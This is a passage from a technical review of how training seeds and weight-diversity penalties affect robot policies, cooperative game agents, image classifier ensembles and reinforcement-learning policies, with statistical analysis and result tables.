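The seeds of other policies differed less clearly. ACT is a network trained from scratch to predict a long sequence of movements at once. Over all amounts of data, one of its four seeds succeeded in 19 of 50 episodes, while the others succeeded in 27 or 28. Cowling noticed the weak seed only after seeing the results and doesn't claim that the difference is real. With 50 demonstrations, SmolVLA's four seeds scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10, a spread unlikely to be due to chance. But no SmolVLA or Diffusion Policy seed was reliably better or worse across different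 amounts of data, so one can't pick a seed that did well with one amount and expect it to do well with another.

### How many repeats are enough?

Suppose a training recipe gives policies with an average success rate of p, and their true success rates vary from seed to seed with variance v. If each policy runs n episodes, the variance of the measured success rates is roughly

v + p(1 − p)/n

where the first part is the seed effect and the second is chance. Take an average success rate of 50 per cent and a true standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds, so v = 0.01. With ten episodes per policy, chance contributes 0.025, and only about 29 per cent of the variance in the scores comes from the seeds. With 100 episodes, chance contributes 0.0025, and the seeds' share rises to 80 per cent.

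Cowling compares the spread of scores with the spread that chance alone would produce. The ratio was 3.0 for Diffusion Policy, 1.6 for SmolVLA and 1.4 for ACT. In the example above, ten episodes per policy would also give a ratio of about 1.4. This comparison is rough because ACT's success rates were often far from 50 per cent, but it shows that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate seed effect.

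The number of episodes needed to tell two particular policies apart depends strongly on how different they are. The next table gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, assuming success rates on either side of 50 per cent.

| True difference in success rate | Episodes needed per policy (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 10 points (45% and 55%) | 390 |
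| 20 points (40% and 60%) | 95 |
| 30 points (35% and 65%) | 40 |
| 40 points (30% and 70%) | 21 |

With only ten episodes each, the two scores must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. In Cowling's examples, scores of 2 and 8 give a p-value of 0.02, and scores of 1 and 6 give 0.06.

Estimating how much the recipe's results vary from seed to seed requires more seeds, not more episodes. If the true success rates follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation from m seeds has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(m − 1)), even with unlimited episodes. This is 41 per cent for four seeds, 24 per cent for ten and 16 per cent for twenty.

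The number of seeds also matters when we only want the recipe's average. In the example above, the standard error of that average would be about 4 percentage points if 200 episodes were divided among 20 policies, and about 8 if they were divided between two.

If a policy's re-test scores vary by more than p(1 − p)/n predicts, something other than chance is affecting them, such as changes in the light or wear on the objects. Diffusion Policy's re-test scores varied 2.2 times as much as chance would predict, but with so few re-tests this is only weak evidence (p = 0.07). The safest plan is to test all seeds in mixed order on each of several days, so that changes in test conditions aren't mistaken for differences between seeds.

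Better measurements can save some of this effort. A success rate counts each 30-second episode only as a success or failure, while the recordings show whether the arm started, whether it reached the ball and how far it missed. Cowling used these details to trace most of the differences between seeds to whether the arm started for SmolVLA, and to how it recovered after a missed grasp for Diffusion Policy.

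### Agents that cooperate only with themselves

Small differences between policies can have severe effects when the policies have to work together. To test this, researchers compare scores from cross-play and self-play in a cooperative game. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play together. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself. If agents score much lower in cross-play, they rely on habits that their new partners don't share.

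The best-known results come from Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must lay down cards of five colours in the right order, and a perfect game scores 25 points. Players can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Experienced players agree on conventions, such as a certain hint meaning "play your newest card".

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with each of several methods. They started from SAD, the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time.

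| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show the differences that appear in cross-play. One SAD agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card". Either convention works well if both players know it.

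But the score of 2.52 overstates the effect of the seed, because the twelve agents had four different network designs, with three seeds each. For a later test with people, Hu and colleagues used a published agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. They had picked this agent for its good cross-play, so a typical one would probably do worse. Even so, the loss from changing only the seed may be much smaller than the table suggests.

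Other-Play is a change to training that discourages arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that stands out, so both players can find it without an agreement.

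In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, like the nine levers. Other-Play shuffles the colour names separately for each player in every training game, so agents can't rely on conventions that depend on a particular colour. Some arbitrary conventions still work. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and it was a poor partner for the others.

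The agents' scores with people followed the same pattern. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with the published self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a follow-up, measures the differences between runs more cleanly, using three-player Hanabi. Ten Other-Play agents trained with different seeds averaged 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 when agents from three separate runs played together. The score fell by more than a quarter even though Other-Play is designed to prevent such a drop. The gap was much smaller for the method the paper introduces, whose most basic version uses no conventions.

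Separate teams would normally write their own code as well as use different seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different code makes cooperation even harder. The researchers programmed Other-Play in 22 slightly different ways, varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each version on a cooperative game called Yokai. They excluded the half of the versions whose agents played badly even with themselves.

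In the remaining 11 versions, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The difference is well within the margin of error, so these programming details had no measurable effect beyond that of the seed. The result covers one game and one training method, and Wolski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the size of the randomness bonus did affect cross-play.

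Cross-play scores in Yokai tended to fall into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, so using only a few seeds is risky. If one run in ten learns an unusual convention, a sample of eight seeds will miss it 43 per cent of the time, and a sample of three will miss it 73 per cent.

The usual practice of averaging over all pairings can also mislead. In one version, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker, and they would take part in 18 of the 28 pairings and lower most of the scores. Wolski and colleagues therefore count each agent in only one pairing per version, which also keeps the scores independent enough for a valid margin of error.

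## Does pushing weight vectors apart make networks compute different functions?

A penalty that pushes weight vectors apart can make networks compute different functions if training them together would otherwise leave them nearly identical. It has little effect on separately trained networks, whose weight vectors are already nearly perpendicular. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

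### Training a line of networks

Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* to get several different networks from one training run. Networks from separate runs make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions improves accuracy, but each network requires a full run. Averaging their weights instead gives a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging the weights of copies saved late in a single run works well, but those copies make more similar predictions.

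Wortsman and colleagues therefore trained a whole line of networks at once. The line runs between two weight vectors, the anchors θ₁ and θ₂, and the network at position λ has the weights

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Each anchor starts from its own random weights. A training step then works like this:

1. Draw λ at random between 0 and 1 and compute the weights θ(λ).
2. Run that one network on a batch of training images and compute its loss.
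3. Compute the gradient g, the direction in weight space in which this loss rises fastest.
4. Give the first anchor the share (1 − λ)g and the second anchor the share λg.
5. Add the gradient of a penalty, β cos²(θ₁, θ₂), and move both anchors a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

If λ is 0.25, the first anchor gets three-quarters of the gradient and the second gets a quarter. Only one network runs on each batch, so training takes little more compute than usual. The penalty is zero when the anchors are perpendicular. With β = 1, the default, a cosine of 0.9 between the anchors adds 0.81 to the loss, and a cosine of 0.1 adds 0.01.

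Step 4 shows why the line needs a penalty. Both anchors move in the same direction, and the gap between them changes only by a multiple of (2λ − 1)g. Since 2λ − 1 is negative as often as it is positive, these changes roughly cancel out if g is similar all along the line. Weight decay also shrinks the gap at every training step, so the separation that came from the random starting weights fades and little replaces it.

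An experiment by Wortsman and colleagues fits this account. They started both anchors from the same weights, and after a few epochs the distance and cosine between the anchors were almost the same as with different starting weights. The final angle between anchors therefore comes from the training procedure and depends little on the starting weights.

### Cosine or distance?

Rewarding distance between the anchors could push them apart without changing what either network computes. Many image classifiers have normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the overall size of a unit's incoming weights, so training could increase the distance by enlarging both anchors. The cosine avoids this problem because it ignores length. Wortsman and colleagues also left the normalisation layers' own scales out of the penalty, because these start at 1 and mostly stay positive.

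The strength of the push depends on the angle φ between the anchors. Differentiating the penalty gives a gradient for the first anchor of length

β |sin 2φ| / ‖θ₁‖

This gradient is at right angles to the anchor, so it turns the anchor and barely changes its length. The push is strongest when two anchors are 45 degrees apart and disappears at 0 and 90 degrees. Two identical anchors would therefore not be pushed apart until the random shares in step 4 had separated them slightly.

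### Angles along the line

The penalty applies only to the anchors, and the other networks on the line are much closer together. Suppose the anchors are perpendicular and both have length r. The dot product of the networks at positions a and b is then r²[(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab], and the squared length of the network at a is r²[(1 − a)² + a²]. For positions 0.25 and 0.75, the dot product is 0.375r² and both squared lengths are 0.625r², so the cosine is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6.

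| Positions on the line | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (the anchors) | 0 | 90° |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.22 | 77° |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.6 | 53° |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° |

Two networks drawn at random from the line have an average cosine of about 0.78. If five networks are evenly spaced along the line, neighbours have cosines of 0.89 to 0.95, whereas five separate runs would give cosines near 0 for every pair.

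Wortsman and colleagues also trained families with up to about six anchors, in which every weighted average of the anchors is a member. They were surprised that averaging the predictions of six random members of a six-anchor family was less accurate than averaging those of just two networks from opposite ends of a line. This is probably because the random members' weight vectors point in similar directions. Even if all six anchors are perpendicular, two random members have an average cosine of about 0.6. The anchors also ended up closer together as their number grew, since each training step penalises only one pair.

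### With and without the penalty

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the anchors ended about 127 apart with the penalty and 40 apart without it. Two separately trained networks were about 173 apart. Perpendicular vectors of equal length have lengths of about 90 if they are 127 apart, and about 122 if they are 173 apart. If the anchors trained without the penalty had lengths between 90 and 122, the cosine of the angle between them was roughly 0.90 to 0.95. On CIFAR-10, the anchors trained with the penalty stayed perpendicular throughout training and remained about as far apart as random starting weights. Without the penalty, they ended only 13 apart.

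To test whether the functions also differed, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the predictions of the networks at positions λ and 1 − λ, which would not improve accuracy if both networks made the same mistakes. They compared penalty strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and reported the accuracies only in plots. Averaging helped little without the penalty, but with it, pairs near the ends of the line came close to the accuracy obtained by averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks, and sometimes matched or beat it.

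This evidence is indirect, because the penalty also tended to make the individual networks more accurate, and more accurate networks give a better average even if they are no more diverse. Wortsman and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs directly, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' class probabilities. If one network assigns 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3. Averaged over the test images, the distance between the anchors was larger with the penalty, which also suggests that the penalty made the networks more diverse.

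Networks on a line in weight space can even be about as diverse as networks from separate runs. Wortsman and colleagues trained a line of WideResNet-50s on ImageNet for three times as long as a standard network, then took two networks from slightly beyond the line's ends, at −0.05 and 1.05. No loss barrier separated these two networks. Neither was more accurate than a standard network, but averaging their predictions was at least as accurate as averaging those of two standard networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly finds that networks joined by a straight low-loss line share only part of their correct predictions, unless they fit the data perfectly.

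Some pairs of networks on the same line were also about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but differed in accuracy on photographs with artificial snow or altered contrast. One training run can therefore produce the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found between runs. For each type of corruption, Wortsman and colleagues then compared a standard network with the best network from eleven positions on the line. They chose the position using the test images, so the comparison can show that a more robust network exists on the line but not how to find it.

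They also tried a penalty on the networks' internal features. For this they split each batch into groups, ran each group through a different network on the line and penalised

|λ₁ − λ₂| cos²(features₁, features₂)

where the features are the signals entering the last layer. The first factor lets neighbouring networks stay similar. This penalty tended to improve both the individual networks and their averaged predictions, and so did simply running several networks per batch. Features are closer to the output than weights are, but the last layer can still undo a difference between them, for example if two networks have the same features in a different order.

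Wortsman and colleagues applied the weight penalty in another setting, stochastic weight averaging, which saves several copies of a network late in a training run and averages their weights. They hoped the penalty would make the copies more diverse, but it didn't improve performance.

### Separate networks and shared weights

Mehrtens and colleagues tested a similar penalty, WeightCos, on networks that do not lie on a line. They stacked the members' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix Θ and trained the ensemble to increase

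log det(Θ Θᵀ)

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 1 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are parallel. WeightCos therefore rewards the same thing as the squared-cosine penalty. (The formula as printed doesn't fix the vectors' lengths, so longer vectors would also raise it.)

They trained ensembles of five ResNet-20s in three designs. In the first, the networks were fully separate. In the second, TreeNet, the members shared their lower layers but had their own upper layers. In the third, BatchEnsemble, the members shared one set of weights and differed only in their multipliers. The table shows the results on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an ensemble that is 80 per cent confident but right 60 per cent of the time has an error of 0.2.

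| Design | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, WeightCos | Calibration error, no penalty | Calibration error, WeightCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 54.3% | 53.7% | 0.170 | 0.166 |
| TreeNet | 52.3% | 51.7% | 0.234 | 0.225 |
| BatchEnsemble | 51.2% | 49.9% | 0.285 | 0.182 |

WeightCos had no clear effect on separate networks or TreeNet. It made BatchEnsemble's confidence much more realistic but did not improve its accuracy. On uncorrupted images, calibration error fell from 0.097 to 0.022. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where calibration error on corrupted images fell from 0.093 to 0.075. On corrupted house numbers from SVHN, it fell only from 0.028 to 0.022, and accuracy dropped by one percentage point.

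The difference between the designs makes sense given how similar their members' weights are to begin with. A ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, so the cosine between two separate networks is around 0.002 by chance alone. Its square is about four millionths, which leaves the penalty almost nothing to reduce. TreeNet's separate upper layers also start out nearly perpendicular. BatchEnsemble's members, by contrast, had cosines of about 1 when Zamyatin and colleagues measured them, so the penalty can reduce them a great deal. Similarly, the penalty has more to reduce in a line of networks, because the anchors drift together when nothing keeps them apart.

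As a second explanation, Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble's members can't easily change their weights without changing their functions, so a change in weight direction is more likely to reflect a change in function. A single member can't reorder its hidden units, because all members share one table of weights. But it can still double the multiplier on a unit's incoming weights and halve the one on its outgoing weights, which leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged.

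It is also unclear whether greater diversity caused the better calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues measured the divergence between members' predictions in TreeNet, where it stayed very low with WeightCos. Without the same measurement for BatchEnsemble, we can't rule out that the penalty improved calibration in some other way, such as by making every member less confident.

The paper's own method, which trains members to give different outputs on images of random noise, worked more widely. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 54.3 to 57.9 per cent for separate networks, from 52.3 to 54.5 for TreeNet and from 51.2 to 54.5 for BatchEnsemble. So separate networks could still improve as a group, but a penalty on their weights didn't achieve this.

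### Perpendicular weights as cause and as symptom

Fort and colleagues observed that networks from separate runs have nearly perpendicular weights and compute different functions. This doesn't show that making two networks' weight vectors perpendicular will make the networks compute different functions, because separate random starts and separate training could produce both properties.

The angle between two networks' weight vectors is a poor indicator of how differently the networks behave. *Boosting Deep Ensembles with Learning Rate Tuning* (2024) tracks the cosine between the weight vectors of image classifiers during training. Pairs trained on the same dataset ended with about the same average cosine as pairs in which one network had learned CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-100. Since the cosine didn't distinguish networks trained on different tasks, it is unlikely to show how differently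 two networks solve the same task.

The robot with two distance sensors shows how the penalty can succeed or fail. Any pair of sensor weights that adds up to 1 is perfect in training, and weight decay alone takes both anchors to (0.5, 0.5). With the penalty, the anchors might instead become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Every network between them has weights (1 − λ, λ), which also add up to 1, so the whole line is perfect in training. If one sensor then fails, the anchor that uses only the other sensor is unaffected, which is the outcome the method is meant to produce.

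The bump detector, which reads 0 throughout training, adds a third weight. The anchors (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71) are also perpendicular, because 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, and every network on the line between them is also perfect in training. The squared weights of each anchor add up to 1, as they do for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the training loss, weight decay and the penalty are the same for both pairs. The new anchors compute different functions, but they differ only when the detector reads 1, which makes one speed up by 0.71 and the other slow down by the same amount. This difference doesn't help if a distance sensor fails, because both anchors then slow down by half.

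Training a whole line rules out some weight differences that don't change the function. If the two ends are copies of one network with differently ordered hidden units, the networks between them usually perform badly, so that line would have a high training loss. WeightCos doesn't rule out such differences between separate networks, because the weights between them don't have to work. This may be another reason why the penalty helped lines more than ordinary ensembles. Training a line doesn't prevent the bump-detector problem, because weights that have no effect in training can vary freely along the line.

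### Tests from 2026

In *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) applied the squared-cosine penalty to a small language model of about 130 million weights. Each of its main layers contained eight subnetworks, called experts, and sent every token through two of them. The experts' weights were already almost perpendicular, with an average squared cosine of 0.0005. The penalty did not reduce this figure, which rose to 0.0028 at the highest strength tested. The outputs of the two experts chosen for a token had an average squared cosine of 0.56 to 0.59 at every strength reported, including zero.

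Kim also explains how perpendicular weights can give similar outputs. Suppose one layer passes on two inputs unchanged and another flips the sign of the second input. Their weights, written row by row, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which are perpendicular. But both layers turn (5, 0) into (5, 0), and if the second input is usually small, their outputs will usually be similar. The penalty didn't bring the experts' weights any closer to perpendicular, though, so the experiment can't show how a successful penalty would have affected their outputs.

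The penalty did change the angles in experiments that Gillis, Spadon and colleagues reported in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026). They froze a trained image classifier and attached 32 new final layers, or heads, which all learned the same classes from the same features. A linear classifier on fixed features has in effect a single best solution, so the heads should converge without the penalty, and they did. On one classifier, the average absolute cosine between heads was about 0.96 without the penalty and 0.03 with it.

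The change in angle helped modestly. Gillis and colleagues used disagreement between heads to detect unfamiliar images, and scored the method by the chance that an unfamiliar image causes more disagreement than a familiar one. The score rose from 0.746 to 0.771 for classes left out of training, and from 0.845 to 0.869 for house numbers. On a weaker classifier, it rose by 0.01 for the left-out classes and fell by about the same amount for house numbers.

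Even with nearly perpendicular weights, the heads made far more similar predictions than separately trained networks did. The variance of the predictions was 0.00005 for ten heads and 0.022 for ten separate networks, about 400 times as much.

The benefit disappeared when each head had two layers and the penalty applied to the first. A diversity score based on the heads' internal signals was 0.015 with or without the penalty, and the variance of their predictions hardly changed. The second layer could cancel differences in the first. For example, one head's first layer might pass on two features unchanged, while another's rotates them by 90 degrees. These layers' weights, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1, 0), are perpendicular, but both heads compute the same function if the other head's second layer rotates the features back.

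Gillis and colleagues then replaced the weight penalty with one that reduces correlations between the heads' internal signals on the training images. In the two-layer heads, this raised the diversity score from 0.015 to 0.52 and the detection score for left-out digits from 0.888 to 0.944. On the weaker image classifier, it raised the variance of the predictions to 0.009, much closer to that of separate networks. But these heads were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than those trained with the weight penalty, scoring 0.591 against 0.644 for left-out classes and 0.605 against 0.679 for house numbers.

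## Do policies trained to have different weights cope better with a changed environment?

In simulation, an agent that can choose among policies trained to have different weights usually earns more reward in a changed environment than an agent with a single policy. Gaya and colleagues found this with Line of Policies, which applies the line of networks and the squared-cosine penalty to reinforcement learning. The method outperformed most rival methods, but the published results include no run without the penalty, so they don't show that the different weights caused the gain.

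### Training a line of policies

The agent trains in a single environment. As in the line of networks, each policy is a weighted average of two anchors, and its position z is the share of the first anchor. Training looks for the anchors that maximise

E over z [ expected return of the policy at z ] − β cos²(θ₁, θ₂)

with z drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For the simulated robots, Gaya and colleagues used PPO, and one round of training works like this:

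1. Draw several values of z and run the policy at each of these positions in the training environment.
2. Use a second network, the critic, to estimate the return each policy could expect from each state it visited.
3. Adjust both anchors so that actions that led to more than the expected return become more likely, while also lowering the penalty.
4. Train the critic on the returns that the policies actually collected.

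PPO keeps each adjustment small. In these experiments, raising the probability of a good action by more than 30 per cent in one round did not improve the training objective any further. For tasks with few possible actions, Gaya and colleagues used a simpler algorithm called A2C.

The critic receives z as an extra input because policies on the same line may earn different rewards from the same state. Suppose that, from a given state, the policy at 0.1 usually earns 60 and the policy at 0.9 usually earns 40. A critic without this input would predict about 50 for both. The first policy's usual actions would then look 10 points better than expected, and the second's would look 10 points worse. With z as an input, the critic can predict 60 and 40, so training responds only to actions that were unusually good or bad for that policy.

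Although a line has twice as many weights as a single policy, it needed about the same number of interactions with the environment on the simulated robots.

### K-shot selection

The anchors stay fixed after training. For K = 5, the method runs the policies at z = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the test environment and keeps the policy with the highest return. One episode per policy is enough in a deterministic environment. Gaya and colleagues used ten episodes per policy in most of the environments with random variation.

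The choice of policy can greatly affect the reward. In a demonstration on their website, Gaya and colleagues list the rewards of five policies from one line on an altered cheetah: 0, 1,675, 5,736, 2,194 and 1,102. A policy picked at random would earn 2,141 on average, so trying all five and keeping the best more than doubles the expected reward. They picked this example to illustrate the method, so the gain may be smaller in a typical case.

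Selection works less well when chance affects the trial episodes. Suppose the true returns of five policies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each trial adds noise with standard deviation ν. On average, the true return of the chosen policy is then

1.16 σ² / √(σ² + ν²)

above the mean. Without noise this is 1.16σ, and with ν = σ it falls to 0.82σ. The cheetah and Ant simulations are deterministic, so there a single trial always identifies the best of the policies tried. The scores also leave out the return earned during the trials. A fall costs nothing in simulation, but K trials on a physical robot might include several falls.

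### Rewarding recognisable behaviour

The main rival in these experiments, DIAYN+R, encourages differences in behaviour directly. DIAYN is short for "Diversity is all you need", the title of a 2018 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, and R stands for the task's reward. One network plays the part of all K policies and receives the policy's number z as an extra input. Another network, the discriminator, sees a state and estimates which of the policies produced it. At each step, policy z receives

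r(s, a) + β log p(z|s)

where r(s, a) is the ordinary reward and p(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct policy. If the discriminator is certain and right, the second term is 0. If it can only guess among five policies, the term is β log 0.2, or −1.61β. Each policy therefore earns more by visiting states that the others avoid.

The reward for being recognisable can conflict with the task. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a perfectly recognisable policy earns about 160 points more than an unrecognisable one at β = 0.1, and about 16,100 more at β = 10. The four-legged robot Ant earns roughly 7,700 in an ordinary episode, so at the higher setting the policies can gain more by being recognisable than by running well. Consistent with this, DIAYN+R's return on the unchanged Ant was 7,739 at β = 0.1, 5,388 at β = 1 and 4,430 at β = 10. The line's return stayed between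 7,630 and 7,670 at the same three strengths of its own penalty.

DIAYN+R and the penalty on weights also favour different kinds of variety. The two-sensor policies A and B visit the same states in training, so a discriminator couldn't tell them apart and DIAYN+R wouldn't reward learning both. A weight penalty could produce that pair. But when a robot can pass a box on either side, DIAYN+R rewards one policy for going left and another for going right, while two policies with perpendicular weights might both go left.

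Other methods limit how much return a policy may give up for diversity. SMERL, introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, adds a diversity bonus only when a policy's return over the whole episode is close to the best known. DOMiNO, introduced by Zahavy and colleagues in 2022, maximises the difference between the states that policies visit, while requiring each policy to keep a set fraction of the best return. Gaya and colleagues left SMERL out of their main comparison because it needs complete episodes to assign the bonus, which makes it a poor fit for PPO. They also report that SMERL showed no advantage over a well-tuned DIAYN+R in preliminary tests.

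They compared the line with Lc (latent-conditioned), a 2021 method by Osa and colleagues. Its policies also receive z as an input, but z can take any value in a range. Its discriminator receives the action as well as the state, and training changes the policy directly to make z easier to recognise, without altering the reward.

### Results on the cheetah

Gaya and colleagues trained policies on an ordinary simulated cheetah and tested them on 16 altered versions. Twelve of these either made the feet, shins, thighs or torso 25 per cent larger and heavier, or smaller and lighter, or changed gravity or friction by 25 per cent. The other four changed gravity or friction by 50 per cent. The table shows the average return of the best policy found in K trials, over ten training seeds.

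| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of Policies | 10,413 | 10,589 | 10,691 |
| DIAYN+R | 9,114 | 9,680 | 8,933 |
| Lc | 9,465 | 9,547 | 9,617 |
| Best of five separate runs | 9,410 | n/a | n/a |
| Three anchors, all weighted averages | 9,514 | 9,506 | 9,990 |
| Three anchors, curved path | 8,254 | 8,331 | 8,453 |

A single policy averaged 7,697 with no selection. The separate runs did less well than the line, even with five times as much training.

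The comparison favoured DIAYN+R and Lc, because Gaya and colleagues gave them the β values that worked best in the test environments, which nobody would know in practice, and kept β = 1 for the line. DIAYN+R must be retrained for each K, and its score dropped when it had to learn 20 recognisable policies. A trained line or Lc model can supply any number of policies.

With ten seeds, the size of the line's lead is uncertain. At K = 10, the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the 16 versions, was about 420 for the line and 1,300 for DIAYN+R. If seeds that do badly on one version tend to do badly on all of them, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 440. The measured difference of 909 is roughly twice that, so the line's lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 909.

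Families with three anchors, trained with the same penalty, did worse than the line. Gaya and colleagues note that these families need more training to converge, so the result may reflect unfinished training rather than a limit of the method.

### Masked sensors and altered physics

For Ant, eight of the 15 test environments changed gravity or friction, and seven set between 5 and 35 per cent of the sensor readings to zero. The masked sensors are closest to the failure in the two-sensor example. The table shows selected results with K = 10 and β = 1 for the line.

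| Change to Ant | Single policy | Line of Policies | DIAYN+R, β = 0.1 | DIAYN+R, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings masked | 4,308 | 5,323 | 5,063 | 4,498 |
| 10% masked | 2,770 | 3,978 | 3,486 | 3,413 |
| 20% masked | 1,026 | 1,629 | 1,205 | 1,777 |
| 35% masked | 424 | 640 | 441 | 714 |
| Friction +25% | 7,454 | 7,487 | 7,695 | 6,771 |
| Friction −50% | 2,747 | 4,918 | 4,527 | 3,001 |
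| Gravity +50% | 380 | 1,711 | 921 | 4,564 |
| Average of all 15 | 3,338 | 4,031 | 3,833 | 3,759 |

The line did better than a single policy in every masked-sensor test, which fits the idea that its policies rely on different readings. But it recovered only part of the lost return. With a fifth of the readings masked, the best of ten policies had a return of 1,629, about a fifth of the line's return on the unchanged robot.

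With 50 per cent more gravity, the strongly diverse version of DIAYN+R earned more than twice as much reward as the line. It also did slightly better when many sensors failed. Its average was lower because its policies did much worse on the changes that a single policy handled well, such as slightly higher friction. The better kind of diversity therefore depends on the size and type of the change, and on how much ordinary performance one is willing to lose.

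Lc averaged 4,020 on Ant at its best setting, practically the same as the line's 4,031. Lc's policies share all their weights and differ only in the input z, so perpendicular weights aren't necessary for this level of performance.

### Results on smaller tasks

The next table gives scores on other tasks, averaged over each task's test environments. Lc works only with continuous actions, so Gaya and colleagues adapted DIAYN+R to use a continuous z, as Lc does. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

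| Task | Single policy | Line of Policies | DIAYN+R | DIAYN+R, continuous z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 143.4 | 149.9 | 168.1 | 156.1 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −99.7 | −93.2 | −97.0 | −93.6 |
| Pendulum | −52.7 | −28.9 | −47.1 | −44.0 |
| MiniGrid (find the way through rooms) | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.248 | 0.443 |
| FruitBot (a video game) | 11.1 | 16.4 | 11.5 | n/a |

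DIAYN+R did best on CartPole, mostly because of one test in which the pole was twice as long as in training. It scored 163 out of 200 on that test, against 56 for the line and 54 for a single policy. Gaya and colleagues point out that an agent can balance a pole equally well towards the left or right of the track. The policies can therefore visit different states without losing return, so the usual conflict between recognisability and reward disappears.

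On MiniGrid, the line and the continuous version of DIAYN+R performed almost equally well, while the ordinary version did much worse. Having a continuous range of policies seems to matter more there than how training makes them differ. On Pendulum, the continuous version did only slightly better than the ordinary one, and the line clearly outperformed both.

In FruitBot, varying only part of the network was enough to improve results. The policy processed images through three blocks of layers, and only the weights in the last block depended on z. On levels not used in training, the line of policies scored almost 50% higher than a single policy.

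### Do policies on the line behave differently?

Gaya and colleagues tested whether the different weights led to different behaviour by recording five policies from each line on the cheetah. They then trained a small classifier to identify which policy had produced a given state. The classifier was right 82 per cent of the time in the training environment and 87 per cent in the test environments, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. For five DIAYN+R policies, it was right 100 per cent of the time in both.

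So the policies on a line visit recognisably different states even though the penalty applies only to their weights. Gaya and colleagues think the rise from 82 to 87 per cent occurs because policies with different weights react differently to unfamiliar states, which would match what happens when a redundant sensor fails. A simpler possibility is that some policies can't cope with a heavier torso and may fall over, and a cheetah lying on the ground is easy to distinguish from one that is running. The classifier would then improve because of these failures, even if the working policies were no more varied than before.

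A high score also doesn't require a large difference. If one policy always holds the torso a degree lower than another, a classifier can learn to separate them, although both may fail on the same slippery floor. DIAYN+R's policies were perfectly recognisable but got less reward than the line in most tasks. So how easily policies can be told apart is a poor guide to how useful it is to have all of them.

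The trials give more direct evidence of useful variety, because policies at different positions on the line did best in different test environments. When the researchers made the cheetah's torso 50 per cent larger and heavier, only one of the five policies, at z = 0.5, kept it upright. On a cheetah with enlarged shins, the policy at z = 0.75 did best.

The best policy was usually a mixture rather than one of the two anchors, although the anchors made up two of every five policies tried. The mixtures are closer together than the anchors are.

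### Does the gain come from different weights?

The comparison with a single policy mixes two effects, because the line had several attempts in each test environment and the single policy had only one. Choosing the best of several policies raises the score even if they differ by chance alone. If returns follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected best of five is

m + 1.16 s

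where 1.16 is the average of the largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws the factor is 1.54, and for twenty it is 1.87.

On the cheetah, selecting the best of five separate runs with no penalty raised the average return from 7,697 to 9,410, a gain of 1,713. The line with K = 5 gained 2,716, so ordinary training and selection could account for about 63 per cent of its advantage over a single policy. Single policies had an average standard deviation of about 2,100 between seeds, so the formula predicts a return near 10,150 for the best of five. The actual return was lower, probably because a few failed runs widened the spread without improving the best ones.

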